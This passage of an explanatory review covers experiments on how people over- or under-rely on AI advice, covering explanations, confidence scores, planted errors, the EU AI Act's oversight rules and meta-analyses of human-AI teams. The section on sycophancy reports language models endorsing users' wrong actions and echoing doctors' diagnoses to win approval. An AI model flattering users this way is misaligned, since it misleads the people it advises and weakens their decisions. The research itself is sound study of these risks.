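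An explanation may also contradict what an expert knows. If the software counted low blood oxygen as evidence against a clot, a doctor would have good reason to doubt it, because low oxygen is a recognised sign of one. The doctor has less reason for doubt if the software gives weight to an unfamiliar combination of blood results. The combination could be a real pattern that doctors have not noticed, or an accident of the hospital's records, and the doctor cannot tell which from the explanation alone. Fok and Weld point out that people who see a contradiction often find it more convenient to explain it away, so an expert's knowledge offers less protection against wrong advice than one might expect.

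Too much information could also make people distrust advice. A doctor given a list of 40 weighted factors might ignore the advice because there is no time to read them all. This distrust is unwarranted, because the length of the list is no evidence that the diagnosis is wrong. But people do not necessarily distrust advice when its explanation is difficult. In the maze experiments, people given long written directions accepted wrong answers about as often as people given no explanation.

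Fok and Weld would judge whether a person was right to distrust an AI by what that person could have known at the time. They object that the usual definition of appropriate reliance makes it inappropriate to accept advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time in the one case where it turns out to be wrong. They ask instead whether, given the available information, the AI was more likely than the person to be right. This test is fairer to the person but harder to measure, because researchers must estimate both probabilities for each kind of case.

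### Rationales and sources from language models

Language models usually give reasons without being asked, and the reasons are fluent even when the answer is wrong. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults yes-or-no questions that most people get wrong, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each participant saw eight answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of them wrong. The researchers prepared the answers with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. Some answers came with a written rationale, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

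| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Correct decisions, AI right 50% of the time | Correct decisions if the AI were right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 60% |
| **Rationale** | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 69% |
| **Sources** | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 67% |
| **Both** | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 71% |

Rationales increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, much as Bansal and colleagues had found with an older kind of AI. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, and sources alone gave the best results in the experiment. The last column assumes a more accurate AI, with people accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Rationales alone would then do slightly better than sources alone, and both together would do best, because accepting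 right answers would matter more. Every figure in that column is still below the 85% that people would get by always agreeing.

Kim and colleagues picked questions on which people did worse than chance, so the wrong answers were unusually tempting, and participants who saw no supporting information accepted them more often than right ones. The sources were also real and mostly accurate. Irrelevant or invented sources would protect people less from accepting wrong answers.

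Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link to a source, and only 45 clicked in all four of the tasks that offered them. Some wrote afterwards that the presence of links made an answer more credible, and 29 said they had rejected answers because there were none. Sources therefore help partly by letting people check an answer and partly as a sign of quality, but a model can also add sources to a poor answer.

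People accepted wrong answers somewhat less often when the rationale contradicted itself (69.7%) than when it was consistent (83.3%). In the Brazil example, Theta answered yes but gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and South America's as about 430 million, which is roughly half. Only three of the 12 wrong rationales contained a contradiction, and the researchers did not plant them, so other features of those three questions may explain some of the difference. But people still accepted most of the answers that were contradicted by their own rationales, so they would probably accept a subtler error in a medical rationale even more often.

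### What a model's confidence reveals

A language model assigns a probability to its answer, which can serve as a measure of confidence, but users normally see only the text. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of that information the text conveys to them. The study showed 301 people answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old models, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right.

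An AI's stated confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. An AI that is right in 85% of cases and always reports 85% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its score cannot help a doctor decide which diagnoses to check.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while readers' estimates scored only 0.59 or 0.60, little better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy.

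Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were much less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" than when it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident in the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A doctor could therefore find a diagnosis more convincing just because the model wrote two paragraphs about it instead of one.

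Wording that matches the model's confidence should help. Steyvers and colleagues estimated its effect by keeping only the responses in which wording and confidence matched. Readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to a doctor, who can order another test.

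Even a model that reported its confidence perfectly would leave many errors undetected. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) collects later measurements and finds that discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, mostly falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. By its estimate, a model with a 25% error rate would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce that rate to 5%.

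People can still use confidence scores to decide which answers to check. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI made seven of its eight mistakes in the half of the reviews where it was less confident. It was right on the other 18 reviews in that half, so rejecting all its less confident answers would discard 18 right answers to catch seven errors. Someone who carefully reread only those 25 reviews could catch most of the errors with half the work of rereading all 50.

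### Advisers that agree with the user

A model can also gain trust by agreeing with the person who consults it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied this in advice about personal conflicts. They found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. They tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models' responses cleared the writer of wrongdoing in 51% of cases.

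In the more realistic of two experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds. The researchers set up one version of the AI to endorse the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and another to avoid doing so. On seven-point scales, people who used the agreeable version felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

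These conflicts had no objectively correct answer, and the participants were not making professional decisions, so the experiment does not show how often an agreeable adviser would mislead a doctor. But the AI in Everett and colleagues' trial often repeated the diagnoses doctors had given it, so the tendency to agree with users is not confined to personal advice. Cheng and colleagues also warn that developers have little reason to discourage this tendency, because users give agreeable responses higher ratings.

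Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios would miss much of the harm because they leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Suppose a doctor wrongly diagnoses a strained muscle and the AI agrees, although it would have suggested a clot if it had not seen the doctor's answer. The patient has lost a correct second opinion, but the ratios exclude the case because the doctor and the AI gave the same answer.

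## Experiments on whether people catch wrong advice

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many that advise doctors, recruiters and welfare offices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret their output, override it in any particular case, and stop the system safely. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it. If a system identifies people by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

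None of these requirements apply yet. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed the original date of 2 August 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems used in certain listed fields and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, includes employment, education and access to essential services among the listed fields, so software that ranks job applicants would come under the December 2027 date. Software that reads mammograms usually counts as a medical device and has until August 2028. If a model of a system is on the market before its date, the developer can keep selling it without meeting the requirements unless the design changes significantly, so some hospitals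 may use exempt systems for years.

In 2022 Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms and argued that, on the evidence, people cannot do what the policies expect of them. He thought such policies could do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security about faulty algorithms. He wanted agencies to show evidence that people could oversee an algorithm before adopting it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, criticises Article 14 more narrowly. It argues that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on developers does not adequately address the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

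The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, thinks oversight can work if organisations set it up properly. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) adopts four necessary conditions from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate the system's decisions, the freedom to overrule them, and intentions that suit the role, such as wanting a fair outcome. Clerks in Poland's job centres had a way to intervene but little practical freedom to use it. But a radiologist could meet all four conditions and still fail to notice that the AI had missed a cancer. Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Experiments are the most direct way to find out what share people do catch.

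### Planting errors

In these experiments, researchers take cases with known answers, prepare advice that is wrong on some of them, and count how often people accept the wrong advice. They need to plant the errors because a good AI makes too few of its own. A radiologist who read 40 mammograms with an AI that was right 95% of the time would see only about two mistakes.

Planting more errors gives better statistics but, as in the hotel-review experiment, may make people more suspicious than they would be at work. An error that a researcher invents may also be easier or harder to spot than one the AI would make. People might have made some of the same mistakes without advice, so an experiment needs either a first reading before the advice is shown or another group that reads the same images without it.

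### Clinicians who received wrong advice

According to the EDPS, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists believed that the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

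| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Inexperienced** | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| **Moderately experienced** | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| **Very experienced** | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even the small group of very experienced radiologists chose the right category less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Every image came with a suggestion, so the experiment does not show how many of these mistakes the radiologists would have made alone. But unless the 12 images with wrong suggestions were much harder than the rest, the advice must have caused many of them. These figures are not rates of missed cancer, because a change of category does not always change the woman's care.

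Faulty advice from language models can also mislead doctors. In a 2025 trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from GPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those who received the advice without the added errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 21. Because both groups received AI advice, the trial does not show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

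All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. This suggests that general training may not be enough, although the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

Wrong advice can do more damage if it comes with a simple explanation. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians made significantly worse choices.

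Average accuracy can hide the harm caused by wrong AI advice. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* criticises most safety evaluations for this reason, drawing on experiments in which nurses and nursing students used AI to recognise patients about to have an emergency. Suppose nurses working alone are right in 80% of cases, and an AI is right in 95 of 100. With the AI's advice, the nurses' accuracy rises to 85% on those 95 cases but falls to 30% on the other five. Their overall accuracy rises to about 82%, so the hospital would report an improvement, although patients in the five cases where the AI is wrong are much worse off.

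### An AI chosen because it was wrong

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used an AI that was wrong almost every time. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had no AI, while others could ask the language model Step 3.5 Flash for an answer or, in the last experiment, saw its answer automatically. In the last three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

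| Experiment and payment | Declined to answer, alone | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, alone | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1a, no payment** | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| **1b, no payment** | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| **2, no payment** | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| **2, payment** | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| **3, no payment** | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
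| **3, payment** | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| **4, no payment** | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| **4, payment** | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups without payment in the last three experiments, people were right 27.5% of the time alone and 9.2% with the AI. In the second experiment, the only one to measure confidence, people without payment were also much more confident with the AI, averaging 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6 alone.

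The AI led people to give wrong answers both to questions they would otherwise have declined and to questions they would otherwise have got right. In the third experiment without payment, people working alone declined 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With the AI, they declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. Of the 47-percentage-point rise in wrong answers, 30 points correspond to the fall in declined questions and 17 to the fall in right answers. Most experiments on reliance would miss the fall in declined questions, which was the larger effect, because they make everyone give an answer. A doctor who says "I don't know" can order a test or ask a colleague, so losing that response matters even if the doctor's own guess would have been no better than the AI's.

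Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that the drop in "I don't know" answers cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. On the questions they chose, the AI gave almost no correct information, and people with access to it got fewer answers right. If the AI had usually been right, people might have declined fewer questions because they knew more with its help, and relying on it would have been sensible.

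That conclusion is right about the tool but less clearly right about the participants, who did not know that the researchers had chosen questions the AI would get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered five of the six questions correctly, so someone used to a better model had some reason to expect a good answer. People working alone got only about 28% right, and an adviser would not have to be very reliable to beat that. Fok and Weld prefer to judge such decisions by what a person could have known at the time. By that standard, many participants may have been reasonable to accept the AI's answer, though their confidence of 76 out of 100 is much harder to defend.

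Because of the same choice, the experiments also cannot show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, or whether an AI that was usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much. The questions were about film details, so the results do not show how a doctor would behave. The paper had not been peer reviewed when IBM interviewed Capraro about it. But experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, secretly varied an AI's accuracy and also found that people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident.

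### Advisers that are usually right

People have less reason to keep checking an AI that is usually right. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 CVs and randomly varied the quality of the AI that advised them. Recruiters with the better AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV, put in less effort and were more likely to automatically select the candidate the AI recommended. Recruiters with the worse AI learned to work with it and improved.

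More experienced recruiters accounted for these effects, whereas experience had protected Dratsch's radiologists. This may be because experienced recruiters have more skill to lose when they stop applying it, but the two experiments differ too much to settle the question. Dell'Acqua's result means that a hospital cannot assume its doctors will keep catching the same share of errors after an AI upgrade, though it is not a good reason to buy a worse AI.

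The way an AI presents its help may also affect vigilance. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes his research comparing systems that give direct answers with systems that help people think a problem through. People given direct answers came to rely on the system more over time. When it later gave incorrect guidance, they were worse at detecting even obvious errors. Spatola gives no figures in the essay, so readers can't tell how large the decline was or how long it took to develop.

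If the finding holds for clinicians, a short trial could make an AI that gives direct answers look better than it is, because the time savings would appear in the first week while the loss of vigilance might appear only after months of good advice. Spatola therefore recommends testing whether officials can still detect an AI's failures after using it repeatedly. A hospital could do the same by planting errors in the software's advice when doctors start using it and again six months later.

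### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. In studies of advice between people, summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when moving halfway would be more accurate. If you guess that a house is worth $300,000 and an equally good judge says $360,000, you would typically settle on about $320,000, when $330,000 would be the better estimate.

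In several experiments in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people used information from business-school applications to predict how well students would do, and a statistical model made the same predictions. Participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore seen its mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it do better than a human forecaster. The human forecasts contained 15% to 29% more error than the model's, so choosing them cost people money.

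These participants had to choose between the model and the person for a whole series of forecasts, rather than consult an adviser on each case. In later experiments, the same researchers let people adjust the model's forecasts. This made people much more willing to use the model, even when they could change each forecast only slightly, and their forecasts improved as a result. The override power that Article 14 requires might therefore make people more willing to use a good system, a benefit its critics rarely mention.

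Feedback may explain why people abandon a good model after seeing it err but accept false answers about films. Dietvorst's participants saw how far each forecast was from the truth, while people answering film questions had no such record of the AI's mistakes. The quiz players studied by Gor and colleagues likewise muted AIs after seeing them give wrong answers. If so, the same doctor might rely too much on an AI whose errors come to light years later and too little on one whose errors are obvious the next day. This explanation is still a guess, because no experiment described here varies only the feedback.

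Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied under-reliance among professional radiologists, who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions improved their assessments when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. Giving the radiologists the patient's clinical history did improve their accuracy.

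The researchers attributed this to two errors. Radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, and they did not account for the overlap between the two. The same radiologist can make both errors, although the first leads to adjusting an estimate too little and the second to adjusting it too much. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of pneumonia at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the AI has new evidence that should multiply the odds by four, raising the chance to 50%. A radiologist who underweights the evidence might only double the odds and arrive at 33%, which is too low. But if the AI's evidence is a shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account, the chance should stay at 20%, so a radiologist who doubles the odds arrives at an estimate that is too high.

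Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore help in some cases and hurt in others. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that, unless radiologists corrected both errors, a hospital would do best to give most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to both. This seriously challenges Article 14, which assumes that a person overseeing the AI adds something to it. But the calculation covers diagnostic accuracy and radiologists' time, and a hospital may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as having someone who can answer to the patient.

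### Making people decide first, or wait

If people accept wrong advice because they stop thinking, designers can try to interrupt their quick judgements with techniques called cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked for it. Others saw the suggestion straight away, with a simple explanation.

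Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance compared with simple explanations, but did not eliminate it. People gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A company that chose software by user satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the designs that best protected people from the AI's mistakes. The benefit was greater, on average, for people who enjoy effortful thinking. These people may need the help least, so average over-reliance can fall even if the least careful overseers barely improve.

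Committing to an answer first can also make people worse at accepting good advice. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also considered it less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step seems to have made them more attached to their own answers without making them better at recognising good advice. Schoeffer and colleagues suspected this problem in reliance experiments that ask for an answer first.

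Recording their own opinions did not make the veterinary radiologists slower overall. Doctors have to form an opinion anyway, and recording it may take only a few seconds. By contrast, a 30-second delay before each recommendation would take an hour a day from a radiologist who reads 120 images, unless they could do something useful in the meantime.

The EDPS suggests asking overseers to decide on non-urgent tasks before they see the advice, partly because comparing their answers before and after helps to detect automation bias. That is probably the best argument for the practice, since neither the veterinary study nor the trial by Everett and colleagues shows that deciding first reliably improves decisions.

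### Training and accountability

Training can cover AI in general or the weaknesses of one system. The amended AI Act requires developers of AI systems and organisations that use them to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee any specific level of it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had more training in AI generally than many hospitals would provide, and deliberate errors in the AI's advice still lowered their scores.

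The evidence for more specific training is stronger. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people operate a simulated process-control system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Participants who had experienced failures of the aid during training checked its recommendations more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures could occur, but some still followed a false diagnosis. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave people descriptions of how an AI performed on different kinds of cases, such as a type of image on which it often failed. In experiments with 225 people, these descriptions could improve accuracy by helping people identify the AI's failures and encouraging them to rely on it where it performed well.

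This seems the most promising of the remedies because it can reduce both kinds of error. A radiologist who knows that the AI often fails on dense breast tissue can look harder at those images and accept more of its advice on the others. But somebody has to discover the weakness first, and update the description when the software changes. The description also doesn't help people catch random errors.

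Making people accountable also helps somewhat. In the film experiments, payments made people ask the AI for fewer answers and raised accuracy among those with access to it by 5 to 7 percentage points. They still did much worse than people working alone. In the third experiment, the average person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions with the AI and about 3 cents without it. Someone who declined every question would have lost nothing. A 10-cent penalty is tiny compared with what a doctor risks by making a mistake, so these results do not show how much the gap would narrow with larger stakes.

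What people are accountable for also matters. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced automation bias. Liu and Wu's results suggest that a reminder at the moment of disagreement may work better than a general statement of responsibility.

Employees are accountable to their employer as well as to the people they make decisions about. The EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in which 1,400 professionals took part in hiring and lending experiments. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from an AI that was not. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A lender who notices that the AI is discriminating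 can still approve its recommendation, so better vigilance would not solve this problem.

Adding a second overseer, as Article 14 requires for identifying people, catches more errors but blocks more correct results. Suppose face-recognition software proposes 100 matches, of which 15 are false, and a checker rejects 40% of the false matches and 5% of the true ones. One checker would stop six false matches and about four true ones. Two checkers working independently, either of whom could block a match, would stop nearly ten false matches and about eight true ones, so the second checker stops almost four more false matches and about four more true ones. That is worthwhile if a false match could send an innocent person to jail, but it might not be if a match only opens a door. If both checkers tend to trust the software on the same faces, the second will catch fewer additional errors.

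Employers can also plant errors at work. Some airport X-ray machines use Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictional weapon to the image of a real bag at unpredictable intervals and tells the screener immediately whether they spotted it. The EDPS recommends this approach to keep overseers alert. It tests whether people notice a threat, not whether they resist wrong advice. A hospital could adapt it by adding old scans with known diagnoses to a radiologist's workload and attaching deliberately wrong AI advice, as long as the software revealed the test before anyone acted on the result. The radiologist would get prompt feedback, which ordinary cases rarely provide, and the hospital could estimate how many errors its overseers catch.

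An estimate of a person's catch rate takes time to become reliable. If a radiologist had one planted case every working day and caught 20 of the first 50, the estimate after ten weeks would be 40%, give or take about 14 percentage points.

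## What the experiments show when pooled

A single experiment covers one task, one AI and one group of people. A meta-analysis combines many experiments and needs a common scale, because one experiment may count correct diagnoses while another measures errors in house price estimates. One such scale is Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups, with a small correction for experiments with few participants. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative g means the first group did worse than the second.

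### The average of 106 experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, looked for experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 qualified. These were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and reported 106 experiments and 370 separate effects.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
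|---|---|---|
| **Augmentation: people with AI against people alone** | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| **Synergy: people with AI against the better of the two alone** | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| **Synergy where people were better alone** | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| **Synergy where the AI was better alone** | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| **Synergy in decision tasks** | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| **Synergy in creation tasks** | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

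On average, people did clearly better with AI than without it. If scores follow a bell curve, an augmentation effect of 0.64 means that the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the pair usually did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, like the doctor who scored 65 alone and 82 with an AI that scored 85 on its own.

In decision tasks, people chose from a fixed set of options, while in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. About 85% of the effects came from decision tasks, and their average of −0.27 is the more relevant one for AI advisers. The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person creating something can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI, whereas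 in most decision experiments the person and the AI each make the whole decision. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether dividing the work helps.

### Why it matters who is better alone

The largest difference in the table is between cases where people did better alone and cases where the AI did. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with two tasks from experiments by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for both.

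| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| **Classifying images of birds** | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. The figures give this some support. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, at least one of the two would have been right on about 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds. Always choosing the right answer when either had it would therefore have beaten the better member by about 15 points on the reviews and 14 on the birds. The room for improvement was similar, but the pairs scored four points below the better member on the reviews and nine points above it on the birds.

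But pairs can gain on one task and lose on the other even if people are equally good at judging when to follow the AI on both. The doctor in the 100-case example switched to the AI's answer in 70% of the cases where only the AI was right and 40% of those where only the doctor was right. Someone who switched at those rates on both tasks would score about 72% on the reviews, just below the AI, and 82% on the birds, just above people alone. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed. When they are better than the AI, they can match the better member of the pair by ignoring all advice. When the AI is better, they can match it only by giving up their own answer in almost every disagreement. Better judgement probably explains why the gain on the birds was as large as nine points, but a small gain was possible without it.

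### Explanations, confidence scores and the limits of an average

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference in synergy or augmentation between experiments that gave people explanations or confidence scores and those that did not. They suggest that researchers may wish to pay less attention to explanations and confidence scores and more to the type of task and the division of labour.

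That advice goes further than the result supports. The comparison is mostly between different experiments, with different tasks, participants and AIs, so a modest benefit would be hard to see. Explanations can also have opposite effects that cancel out, as in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, or help only on some tasks, as in the maze experiments. The average could be zero because explanations and scores help in some settings and do harm or nothing in others. Vaccaro and colleagues suspected that explanations work differently with different types of AI but had too few studies to test this.

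The overall average also depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose to study. Vaccaro and colleagues report a heterogeneity of 97.7% for synergy, which means that almost all the variation between results reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance. This percentage does not measure how large the differences are, but the gap between 0.46 on tasks where people were better and −0.54 on tasks where the AI was better shows that they are considerable. If about 30% of results came from the first group and 70% from the second, the overall average would be close to −0.23. With an equal mix, it would be about −0.04. A hospital would therefore learn more from finding out whether its own doctors are better than the software than from the overall average.

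Average performance may also be the wrong measure. In the correspondence published as *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information* for the 2024 paper, one reviewer objects that people stay involved in high-stakes decisions mainly because of rare errors. The reviewer notes that an error rate of 1% or even 0.1% can cripple a software system, yet preventing such errors would barely change an average. Vaccaro and colleagues limit their conclusion to the kinds of performance that the experiments measured. The objection is a good one, but it depends on people catching the rare errors. In Dratsch's experiment, very experienced radiologists got most of their readings wrong when the advice was wrong.

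### Experiments that let people learn

People might do better if they could learn when the AI tends to be wrong, but most of these experiments gave them little chance to. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (version dated 27 August 2026), Berger, Burton and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers. The typical study had one session, no practice and a median of 30 cases. Only ten of the papers included outcome feedback, which means telling participants the correct answer after each decision.

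Berger and colleagues estimated synergy with and without feedback. If their statistical model is right, each credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value.

| Experimental conditions | Number of effects | Synergy (g) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All, without feedback** | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| **All, with feedback** | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| **Explanations without feedback** | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
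| **Explanations with feedback** | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

When people were given explanations, the estimated difference between having and not having feedback was 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. For example, a radiologist who learns the diagnosis after every scan might notice that the AI is usually wrong when it highlights the edge of the image. Without feedback, the radiologist would have no reason to treat that highlighting as a warning.

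The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the estimate is based on 24 effects from at most ten papers. None of the experiments in the 74 papers randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. Bansal and colleagues, for example, gave feedback, but they also chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, and they found synergy with and without explanations. Results like theirs would raise the average for explanations with feedback even if neither the explanations nor the feedback caused the synergy. Berger and colleagues repeated their analysis with each feature that Vaccaro and colleagues had coded, one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. That makes any one of those features less likely to account for the effect,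 but it can't rule out a combination of them or something nobody coded.

These experiments may also understate what feedback can do. Most papers report only average performance over the whole session, which includes early cases judged before anyone has had a chance to learn. If an AI is right 85% of the time, someone who judges 30 cases sees only four or five of its errors, which makes it hard to learn a pattern. Berger and colleagues had case-by-case data for three studies, in which participants learned to follow the better-performing AI only when they had informative signals. Doctors might have years to learn, but their feedback is often late or missing, and Berger and colleagues note that delayed or noisy feedback makes learning harder.

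### Whether participants could have known better

A participant who accepts wrong advice may have had no way to tell that it was wrong. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that in many experiments, including some in the 2024 meta-analysis, even an ideally rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from what the researchers provided. In their view, which Berger and colleagues summarise, such experiments do not justify the conclusion that people are biased in how they take advice.

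Suppose participants have to predict whether a defendant will be re-arrested. They see the defendant's age and record and the AI's prediction, but nobody tells them how often people with such a record are re-arrested or how accurate the AI is. Some will trust the AI too much and others too little, and neither group has reasoned badly. The experiment would still show correctly that these participants scored lower than the AI, so the criticism affects the explanation for the pooled loss of 0.23, not the loss itself. If people lacked the information they needed, a hospital could reduce the loss by telling doctors how the AI performs on different kinds of patients, but this would help less if people already had the information and misused it.

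### Whether over-reliance or under-reliance is more common

If a person and an AI together score below the AI alone, the break-even rule implies that the person overrode more right answers than wrong ones. The pooled loss in experiments where the AI was better therefore suggests that harmful overrides usually outnumbered helpful ones. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an In-Mind article for general readers, argues on similar evidence that people overriding good advice is now a bigger problem than people following faulty systems, which was the concern in early research. It attributes this change to many systems now outperforming experts, and suggests that people override good advice because they want to contribute, underestimate the AI and trust human judgement more.

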